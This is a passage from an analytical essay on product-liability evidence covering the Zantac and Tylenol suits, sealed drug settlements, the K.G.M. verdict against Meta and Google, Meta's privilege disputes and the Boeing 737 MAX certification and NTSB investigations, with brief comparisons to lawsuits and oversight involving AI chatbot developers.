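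Fortune (2024) reported that GSK agreed in October 2024, before the Delaware appeal was decided, to pay $2.3 billion to end lawsuits over Zantac without admitting liability. Nine months later, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the plaintiffs' experts. A company facing tens of thousands of jury trials may settle even when the scientific evidence favors it.

The federal case may not be over. In October 2025, the claimants told the Eleventh Circuit that Rosenberg had weighed the science herself instead of checking the experts' methods. Courthouse News' *11th Circuit open to reviving class action over heartburn drug* describes the judges as receptive, but they had not ruled when Jones wrote in April 2026. Other cases continue in Philadelphia. O'Brien (2026), in *Phila. judge declares recusal issue over in Zantac cases*, reported in November on a dispute over the judge there.

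In July 2026 another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, reversed a judge for excluding too much evidence. The ruling revived more than 500 suits alleging that taking Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism or attention deficit disorder, Williams (2026) reported in *Tylenol autism lawsuits revived by federal appeals court*. The judges cautioned that their decision was not a scientific one, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says Tylenol Maker Must Face Autism, ADHD Suits*.

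Rosenberg's result seems right on the evidence she had. Anyone could buy Zantac and test it, and several groups of researchers had compared cancer rates in people who took it. There is much less research on long conversations with chatbots, so the judge in the San Francisco cases should let the families' experts see OpenAI's usage data before he rules on their methods.

### Sealed settlements and public archives

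A settlement can keep a danger hidden even after lawyers have found it. In June 2005 Eli Lilly agreed to pay $690 million to end more than 8,000 suits over Zyprexa, an antipsychotic linked to weight gain and diabetes. The terms kept the discovery documents secret, including data on how often these side effects occurred. In December 2006 the *New York Times* published material from related suits. According to Kesselheim and Avorn, it showed that Lilly had long played down the risk and had instructed its sales staff "Don't introduce the issue!!!" Zyprexa's label had carried a stronger diabetes warning since 2003, but for 18 months after the settlement doctors still could not see what the company knew.

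An injured person often has good reason to accept secrecy, because the company may pay more for it. But it puts future patients at risk, and they have no say in the settlement. To protect them, Florida bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard. A judge can also require the parties to justify each document they want sealed, though few judges have time to check thousands of them.

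The University of California, San Francisco runs a public, searchable archive that began with tobacco companies' files and now includes drug makers'. Researchers can use it to check one another's quotations, which partly answers the complaint that documents are chosen selectively. But the archive contains only what courts or companies have released.

Data-sharing programmes give researchers access to trial data without a lawsuit. GSK opened one in 2013, and Yale University runs another that handles data from several companies. Researchers usually submit a plan and, if reviewers approve it, analyse patients' data on a secure system. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* calls for much wider access. It describes an unpublished early trial of a heart-rhythm drug in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Drugs of that type probably killed about 50,000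 Americans a year in the 1980s.

### How far approval protects a maker

In 2006 the FDA said that its decisions on a drug's label should override nearly all state-law claims about the drug's safety. Kesselheim and Avorn warned that this would free companies from responsibility for studying and reporting risks properly.

The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's position in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine, where a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. She developed gangrene and lost her forearm. A jury found that Wyeth should have warned more strongly against that method. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of its label shielded it from liability. The Court held that a maker remains responsible for its label and can usually strengthen a warning without waiting for FDA approval. For its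 defense to succeed, Wyeth needed clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning.

Makers of generic drugs have more protection because they must copy the brand-name label. Verus' *The Latest Updates on Zantac & Ranitidine Litigation* explains that Rosenberg dismissed the claims against generic ranitidine makers for this reason. The Court has also shielded medical device makers from many state-law claims over devices that pass the FDA's strictest review.

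No US agency approves general-purpose chatbots before release, so their developers have no comparable defence. If Congress created an approval system, developers would probably ask for such a defence. A later ruling, *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), suggests a sensible limit. It requires a drug maker that says the FDA would have refused a warning to show that it had fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning. Under that rule, Merck could hardly have relied on the FDA's response to the 29 and 17 deaths it reported while withholding the analysis with 34 and 12.

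## Company research as evidence in the Instagram and YouTube trial

Unlike drug makers, Meta and Google were not legally required to run safety trials before releasing Instagram and YouTube, but both studied their users closely. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury that had seen some of their internal documents found that the companies had designed the two platforms negligently. The verdict gives other companies a reason to avoid research on their users, and courts already disagree about whether Meta's lawyers went too far in advising researchers to limit their studies.

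### What the jury decided

The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 when the case went to trial. According to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), she said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that social media had worsened her mental health. Hers was a bellwether trial, in which one of many similar cases is tried to show how the rest may go. Judge Carolyn Kuhl was managing roughly 1,600 such cases in a coordinated proceeding. K.G.M. had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

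K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked infinite scroll, autoplay, frequent notifications, automatic recommendations and filters that alter a user's face. The claims that reached trial were negligence and negligent failure to warn, although news reports often described the case as one about a defective product. California's *Barker* rule, which requires a manufacturer to justify its design, applies only to strict liability, so she had the burden of proof throughout.

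For each company, the jury had to decide:

- whether it was negligent in designing or operating its platform
- whether it knew, or should have known, that the platform was dangerous for minors
- whether it failed to give an adequate warning
- whether its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.
- whether it acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allows punitive damages

Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each answer. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports votes of 10–2 on negligence and harm, and 9–3 on the amount and division of damages. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of each to Meta. Meta's share is $4.2 million and Google's is $1.8 million. Meta's punitive damages were roughly a thousandth of 1% of its shareholders' equity of about $217 billion,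 so the threat to the company comes from the thousands of other lawsuits.

An engineer could not learn from the verdict which feature to remove. Before the trial, Meta asked Kuhl to rule separately on 20 injuries, features and warnings. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), she refused because California procedure allows such a ruling only if it disposes of a whole claim. The jury considered each platform's design as a whole, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted Instagram without infinite scroll.

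### Evidence from inside the companies

The jury reached its verdict without inspecting the recommendation algorithms. Barr had to read Toyota's code because Toyota had not meant the throttle to stick open, and the fault was hidden. Infinite scroll and autoplay, by contrast, worked as intended and were visible to any user. The jury had to decide whether a careful company would have given them to children, so it needed to know what the companies were trying to achieve and what they knew.

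Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) and Daily Journal describe some of the documents:

| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A Meta document saying that to win over teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens" | Meta wanted to attract children early | Whether the product was dangerous for them |
| A Meta memo finding 11-year-olds four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to rival apps | Meta knew that children below its minimum age of 13 used Instagram | Whether they returned because of compulsion or enjoyment |
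| A YouTube target of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 | YouTube set out to increase viewing time | Whether the extra viewing harmed anyone |

None of these three documents measures harm. K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jury that other documents showed top officials knew their products were hurting young people.

Lanier also used the documents to question Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg denied that Meta designs its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them and disputed documents that suggested otherwise. Two jurors said afterwards that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he had seemed to change parts of it. Jurors can find an executive's answers easier to judge than an algorithm, but a badly prepared witness may still have worked on a reasonable design.

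### Which experts could testify

K.G.M. needed outside experts to show that the features could cause psychological harm. The plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding offered 11 witnesses on this point, including the psychiatrist Kara Bagot and Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader. The companies asked Kuhl to exclude them all, but she let 10 testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

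California's version of *Daubert* comes from *Sargon*, a 2012 case. A judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative, rests on material no expert could reasonably use, or does not follow from the material it relies on. The judge may not choose between competing experts. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), her Los Angeles Superior Court ruling, Kuhl compared two appeals court decisions that apply this test.

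In *Garner* (2024), a man's family blamed diesel exhaust for his lymphoma. The trial judge excluded their experts because no study had linked exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose merely because researchers have not finished studying it. In *Onglyza* (2023), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. He had relied on one trial whose result he admitted could be due to chance, and he had ignored studies in people that found no link.

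*Garner* is more favorable to claimants than Judge Rosenberg's Zantac ruling, in which she counted the lack of outside support against the experts. The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco will follow the California rule, which should help the families.

The companies also objected that the experts had not separated the effects of features from those of the posts and videos users saw, which Section 230 covers. Kuhl replied that the companies could still be liable if a feature was itself a substantial cause of harm. That answers the legal objection better than the scientific one, because a study that compares heavy users with light users cannot show whether autoplay or the videos it played made the heavy users unhappy.

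### The companies' defence

Meta and Google blamed K.G.M.'s problems on her childhood, pointing to records of abuse at home and to her father's departure when she was three. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. This evidence was relevant, but she had to prove only that the platforms were a substantial factor, not the sole or main one.

Google used its own records to show that the plaintiff had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feed's launch in 2020. An average over several years could include months of heavy use, and this one doesn't cover autoplay on ordinary YouTube videos, which she had watched since she was six. An expert would need the daily figures to check either point.

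Meta made its best argument on causation at a hearing in October 2025. Its lawyer pointed out that Facebook also has notifications and endless scroll, but K.G.M. was not addicted to Facebook "because she isn't addicted to its content" (Bloomberg Government, *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*). The comparison shows that these features alone were not enough to addict her, but they could still have contributed, because infinite scroll may be compulsive only when a user likes the content.

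The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects how they select and arrange other people's posts. Kuhl held that features such as endless scroll affect users regardless of what the posts contain, and jurors were instructed to ignore the content K.G.M. had seen. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, called this distinction "illusory" and said plaintiffs will always use it to get around the law. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, compared social media to a slot machine that knows a player's favourite games and automatically starts the next round.

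Dickinson's comparison works well for autoplay and notifications. It is less convincing for recommendations, since a recommendation system's function is to choose which content to show. An appeals court could accept the claims about autoplay and notifications but reject those about recommendations, and it would then have to deal with a verdict that did not separate them.

On 9 June 2026, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from K.G.M.'s side, quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta had consciously disregarded children's safety. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed a week later.

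### Later cases and Meta's settlement

The first school district due for trial, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled with the companies in May on undisclosed terms. In the Los Angeles proceeding, lawyers were still arguing in late September about evidence for the next round of trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

User records have repeatedly caused problems there. Snap said another plaintiff, R.K.C., had used the accounts linked to his phone number for less than four minutes in total, and his lawyers replied that he probably had other accounts. Before the second trial, Kuhl let newly produced account data into evidence but barred part of a late analysis by Snap's expert because the plaintiff had no fair chance to respond to it. That is a sensible way to treat data that only the defendant can supply.

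The largest case to follow was a federal trial in Oakland, California, over claims by state attorneys general. It began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The guaranteed part of the main deal is $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Meta owes the rest only if rival platforms accept similar terms. The deal needs court approval and does not end the suits by individuals and school districts.

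The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the design changes. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta will hide like counts from them, ban cosmetic surgery filters and offer a feed that is not personalised. The list includes no ban on infinite scroll or autoplay. An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general, so the states can learn whether Meta complies without a new lawsuit.

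### Whether a safer design would have worked

Company documents can prove that a safer design was available. Béjar told Scientific American that Instagram once showed users a message saying "you're all caught up" when they reached the end of new posts. The company later added suggested posts below it, so people could keep scrolling. Because Instagram had already built a stopping point, a plaintiff would have very strong evidence that one was feasible.

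A stopping point might not have prevented K.G.M.'s depression. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. In a small study, people who used it spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites, and some liked the sites better, but these findings concern time and enjoyment rather than mental illness. Meta has also argued, in its statement on the settlement, that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another.

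Meta could test how a feed that stops affects teenagers by giving one to a randomly chosen group and comparing their sleep and mood with those of other users several months later. This would be far easier than testing an alternative version of an AI model, because switching off autoplay requires no retraining. Outsiders cannot run the experiment at a similar scale. But after the K.G.M. verdict, Meta's lawyers might reasonably worry about how a jury would interpret the results.

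### The incentive not to investigate

An invented example shows how strong the temptation can be. A study costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding that a feature is harmful. Removing the feature would cost the company $40 million in revenue and spare users $100 million of harm. The company can then compare two expected costs:

study and fix: 1 + 0.3 × 40 = $13 million  
do not study: 0.3 × 100 × *s* = 30*s* million dollars

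Here *s* is the share of the harm for which victims recover damages. If they recover only 10%, because they can prove little without the study, skipping the study costs the company $3 million and saves it $10 million. The study pays for itself only if *s* is above about 43%.

A company that doesn't study its product's dangers can still be found negligent, because negligence law covers dangers it should have known about. Former employees can testify that nobody looked for them. Béjar says Facebook never gave infinite scroll or autoplay a meaningful safety review. Research can also help a defendant, and Meta's lawyer cited internal safety work when he asked the jury not to award punitive damages. Even so, a company may decide that a damaging study would hurt its defense more than having no study.

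### Lawyers' advice about research

A company could also try to keep its research secret by involving lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, so that clients can speak frankly and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. It does not protect the underlying facts, and emailing a study to a lawyer does not make the study privileged. But the separate "work product" doctrine may protect research that lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit.

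The privilege has a crime-fraud exception. A court can order disclosure if there is probable cause to believe the client sought the advice to further a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, the exception extends to other misconduct that undermines the fairness of litigation.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 for misleading consumers. Meta handed over files that included four documents, dated November 2022 to July 2023, in which researchers discussed lawyers' advice, and then demanded those four back. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, describes advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use those findings. Another document concerned lawyers' efforts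 to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health when lawsuits over the same subject were already under way.

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought the advice in order to obscure its liability, and she ordered the company to produce the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

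Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court noted that the versions written before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The Los Angeles court held that lawyers may advise on the direction of future research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The Chamber warned that Williams's approach could expose routine advice, such as telling staff not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion. In July the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's order because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

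The California rule is clearer, and a company can follow it without guessing what a judge will call obfuscation. Federal magistrate judge Peter Kang took a similar approach in May to a slide deck that lawyers had wanted changed. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that he kept the lawyers' messages private but ordered Meta to produce other versions of the deck. Anyone can then compare the versions and see what was removed. The method fails if the lawyers get involved before the research begins, because there is no earlier version to compare.

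Even a sound privilege rule can cause long delays. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* that plaintiffs in the federal cases accused Meta of releasing, months after fact discovery had closed, more than 73,841 documents that it had listed as privileged.

### Duties to test and protection for research

Lawmakers could require companies to test for particular harms, as the EU already requires its largest platforms to assess their risks every year. But a company that designs its own test can still choose one unlikely to find anything, or measure many outcomes and report the most favorable, as SmithKline did with Paxil. Requiring companies to register the test plan and the main measure with a regulator before starting would help.

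Courts could instead treat a failure to test as negligence. The claimant would still have to show what the test would have found. A judge could let the jury assume that the test would have revealed the harm. That would raise *s* in the example above, but a company would sometimes pay damages for skipping a test that would have found nothing.

The opposite approach is to protect candid research from use in lawsuits. Most US federal courts have refused to create a general privilege for companies' self-criticism. In 2005, Congress created a narrower privilege for safety analyses that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations. Patients can still get their medical records. A similar law for technology companies might encourage more research, but a broad version would have hidden much of the evidence that K.G.M.'s lawyers used. Companies would also be tempted to label ordinary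 product research as safety analysis.

A better version would protect researchers' opinions and early drafts but not their data or final results, and would apply only if the company promptly gave the results to a regulator. Claimants would lose some of the most quotable emails but keep the measurements, which are more useful for deciding whether the design was reasonable.

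## The Boeing 737 MAX and investigations that depend on the manufacturer

Aircraft makers must tell their regulator far more than Meta or Google do. Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified that its design met federal safety rules. But Boeing employees did much of the checking for the FAA, and the agency apparently never received a simulator result that contradicted one of the design's main safety assumptions. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators from several countries have since explained the design in detail, but no trial has decided whether it was defective.

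### The software and its single sensor

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It worked like this:

1. A vane on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wings lose lift.
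2. MCAS used the reading from only one vane. When the reading was too high, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could interrupt this with a switch on the control column. If the reading stayed high, MCAS started again about five seconds after they released the switch.
4. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

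A faulty vane could therefore make the software push the nose down again and again in normal flight.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for, and correct it within seconds. It therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic". A system with the lower rating did not need a second sensor, so Boeing accepted a single one.

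*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces evidence against that assumption to November 2012. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation, although FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. In March 2016 its managers also let MCAS move the stabiliser much further at low speed, and the company did not then analyse what would happen if a sensor failed.

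Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved that change. He told the committee's staff that he had not known three facts that Boeing had in its files: that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, and that the test pilot had reacted so slowly.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement vane that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day another crew flew the same plane out of Jakarta without that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

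Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval. An alert meant to show when the two vanes disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but the manual it gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines about the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, a vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The crew used the switches, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand, and they appear to have restored the power. MCAS had activated four times by the time the plane crashed, six minutes into the flight, with 157 people on board.

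The FAA had already estimated the danger. In December 2018 it calculated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 coped with a false activation. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. At 150 deaths per crash and $10 million per life, roughly the value US transport regulators used, the right-hand side of Hand's formula is

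P × L = 15 × 150 × $10 million = $22.5 billion.

The burden, B, was small by comparison. The second vane was already on the plane, and the version of MCAS on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker compared two sensors. A contract with Southwest Airlines may have made some safety features look more expensive. Boeing had promised the airline at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots, or as much as $391 million on 200 firm orders and 191 options. A second sensor would not necessarily have triggered that requirement, but even if the whole discount is counted as a cost of safety, B is less than a fiftieth of P × L.

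That calculation uses a figure from after the first crash. In 2012 Boeing would have put P close to zero because it expected pilots to cope. Whether the design was reasonable therefore depends largely on whether Boeing could still expect pilots to cope after its own test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

### What each inquiry could see

Indonesia and Ethiopia each led the investigation of the crash on its territory. The US accident board, the NTSB, took part because Boeing had designed the plane in the United States, and Boeing's engineers advised the board. The FAA also invited aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions to review its certification of the plane's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, chaired the team that wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The NTSB published its own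 recommendations on pilots' reactions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

| Body | Main evidence | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian investigators | Flight recorders, wreckage, maintenance records | Nine contributing factors, from MCAS's design to a badly calibrated vane and the crew's response |
| Ethiopian investigators | Flight recorders, wreckage, the plane's history | MCAS and false sensor data |
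| NTSB | Both foreign investigations, Boeing's safety assessments | Unrealistic assumptions about pilots |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Certification files and briefings | The FAA's incomplete knowledge of MCAS |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews, whistleblowers | Design errors, concealment and weak oversight |

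The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser moving by itself, but not the other alarms and conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty vane also causes. Pilots in the real emergencies had to work out which warning mattered. In a summary of its report, the NTSB said that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, and that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear directions for using them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) lists the NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA, including a reassessment of the MAX, similar checks on most other passenger planes, and "robust tools and methods" for testing designers' assumptions about pilots.

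The House committee had more access to Boeing's internal information than the other bodies. It sent 12 letters requesting records and received nearly 550,000 pages from Boeing but only about 42,000 from the FAA, whose parent department would not say how far its search had progressed. These records included the 2012 simulator result and the emails about the single sensor. Boeing had a reason to cooperate because the committee could subpoena it if it refused. The investigation took 18 months, and the committee published transcripts of its main interviews, which outsiders can use to check the staff's conclusions.

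The investigators disagreed about some important points. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, blamed the false readings on electrical faults dating from the plane's manufacture. The NTSB and its French counterpart thought something, probably a bird, had hit the vane, and complained that the Ethiopians had said too little about the crew's performance. A committee appointed by the US transport department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was broadly sound, whereas the House staff called it "fundamentally flawed". Boeing said it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, and the House staff cited the 2012 test to challenge that defence.

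The dispute about the crews matters less for judging the design than it may seem. Better flying might have saved one or both planes, as it had saved the Lion Air plane a day earlier. But a maker that relies on pilots instead of a second sensor has to consider how ordinary crews, not only the best ones, behave under stress.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA has relied on private engineers for decades because it cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft. It once chose the individual Boeing engineers who acted for it, and they reported to the agency. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed these "authorised representatives" itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit, overseen by an FAA office of about 45. Weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law encouraging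 the FAA to delegate more.

The House committee documented what this arrangement kept from the FAA:

- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact", and an authorised representative agreed to the plan.
- At least four representatives knew about the 10-second simulator result. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.
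- In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, one raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Boeing colleagues dismissed them, and the FAA did not hear of them.
- A representative agreed to delay repair of the disagreement alert for three years.

Boeing did not have to send the FAA the documents that contained the simulator result, and the committee accepted that not every omission broke the rules. The FAA had formal authority over the whole design, but it could only question what it knew about. On the day Boeing approved the stronger version of MCAS, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

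Pressure at work probably made the representatives less willing to speak up. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of respondents had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Yet 90% felt comfortable raising such pressure with their managers. These answers are hard to reconcile, and a regulator that saw only the last figure would have felt reassured. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so hiring more government engineers would not have been enough.

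An AI regulator that relied on a developer's evaluation staff would face similar difficulties. It would need direct contact with those staff and the right to see any test result that contradicts a safety assumption, even if the rules did not require the test.

Congress adopted something close to this for aircraft in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Transportation Today's *House committees request Boeing, FAA records on aircraft issues* credits the House investigation with leading to the act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers from its own staff. It can fine a company whose managers interfere with these employees'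 work. It must also check assumptions about pilots before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

The Act kept delegation because the FAA still needs the manufacturers' engineers. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder but had not ruled it out.

### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees for accidents on roads, railways and water as well as in the air. It therefore uses a party system, in which a manufacturer's own staff take part in the technical investigation. For a crash in the United States, it invites organisations whose products, employees or activities were involved, such as the plane maker, the engine maker, the airline and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. Each party must supply people with relevant technical knowledge, who work in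 groups led by NTSB investigators. Each group examines one subject, such as the engines or the maintenance records, and writes up the facts. At the end, the parties can propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

The rules exclude injured people, bereaved families, lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants from joining the investigation as parties. The parties' representatives sign a statement that they are there to help the investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit, and they promise not to release information without the NTSB's permission.

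Boeing broke that promise in 2024. In January a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. On 25 June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and discussed possible causes. The NTSB said in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that the company had "blatantly violated" the rules and its signed agreement. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the investigation's information. The NTSB also said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at an August hearing, where the company would not be allowed to question other participants.

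ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* notes that the NTSB has no power to fine a company. The board could have expelled Boeing from the investigation, but it may have wanted to keep the employees' expertise. That weakens the threat of expulsion, because a board that needs the manufacturer's help would harm its own investigation by expelling it. The sanction was a clever compromise, since Boeing still had to answer questions but could no longer see the evidence as it came in.

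### RAND's criticism of the party system

Critics had long objected that likely defendants were helping to establish the facts. Salon (1999) reported that concern about these conflicts of interest had led the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, to commission a study from the research institute RAND. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but warned that these conflicts could damage the integrity of an investigation, or at least appear to. It also found that the NTSB lacked training, equipment and control over its information. It recommended that the agency strengthen the party process and draw more on outside experts, such as those in universities and government laboratories.

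Defenders of the system told Salon that every party has a conflict of interest. These conflicts help an investigation when the parties' interests differ. If a plane maker blames the maintenance, the airline's engineers have both the motive and the knowledge to object. The conflicts help much less when the question is about software only the manufacturer understands. For example, neither the airline nor the pilots' union could have told the NTSB about a 2012 simulator test at Boeing.

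The better defence of relying on the manufacturer is practical, because nobody outside the company knows the aircraft as well. An investigator who waited for a neutral expert might miss a fault that could bring down another plane the following week. The manufacturer's engineers can identify a broken part in minutes and say which records exist. Toyota's engineers gave NASA similar help, but some of the information they provided was wrong.

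An investigator may also fail to ask for the right document. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded aboard TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747. The NTSB had been investigating for nearly three years when it received a 1980 Boeing study of heat around such tanks. The study concerned a military version of the 747, so the engineers assigned to the investigation may not have known about it. This resembles Tesla's failed search for the collision snapshot and suggests that an investigation board should be able to search a company's files itself.

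Sometimes the manufacturer lacks the records investigators need. The NTSB asked Boeing who had opened and closed the panel on the Alaska Airlines plane at the factory. Boeing could find no paperwork for the job, and its security system had recorded over the video, which it normally kept for 30 days. Investigators still established that four bolts were missing, partly from a photograph taken at the factory. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. If an AI developer deletes an evaluation of a model, there may be no physical traces like those left by the missing bolts. The NTSB also used the party system after an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and those who propose an incident board for AI have to decide whether to copy that system.

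### Why juries don't see the board's conclusions

Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the final report, which contains the analysis and probable cause, but not to the factual reports that investigators write during the investigation. Lawyers can therefore show a jury the flight data, photographs and measurements in those reports. NTSB employees may testify about what they observed, usually in a deposition, but not about what they think caused the accident.

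The ban protects the investigation. If the NTSB's conclusion could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, companies would have lawyers instruct their engineers, who would then volunteer less. The ban also keeps juries from giving too much weight to an official opinion that neither side can challenge through cross-examination. Besides, the NTSB may recommend a second sensor to prevent future crashes without deciding whether a reasonable company would have fitted one in 2016.

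The ban is also fair to claimants in one respect, because it excludes board conclusions that they had no part in forming. But the facts are admissible, and claimants had no part in collecting those either. A manufacturer may have watched every test and helped to choose which ones to run, while the claimant's expert gets the wreckage months or years later and cannot repeat a destructive test. Letting a neutral specialist watch such tests on behalf of future claimants would reduce this disadvantage without bringing lawyers into the investigation.

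The statute does not mention foreign or congressional accident reports, so judges decide whether to admit them under the ordinary rules of evidence. Judges are often suspicious of a report written by one political party's staff. The emails and test results that the House committee published are more useful to a claimant than the committee's conclusions.

### How the lawsuits ended

In November 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of people killed in the Ethiopian crash, and lawyers for most of the families agreed in return not to seek punitive damages. After that, a jury would only have to decide how much money each family should get. It would not have to rule on the design of MCAS, even though so much evidence was public.

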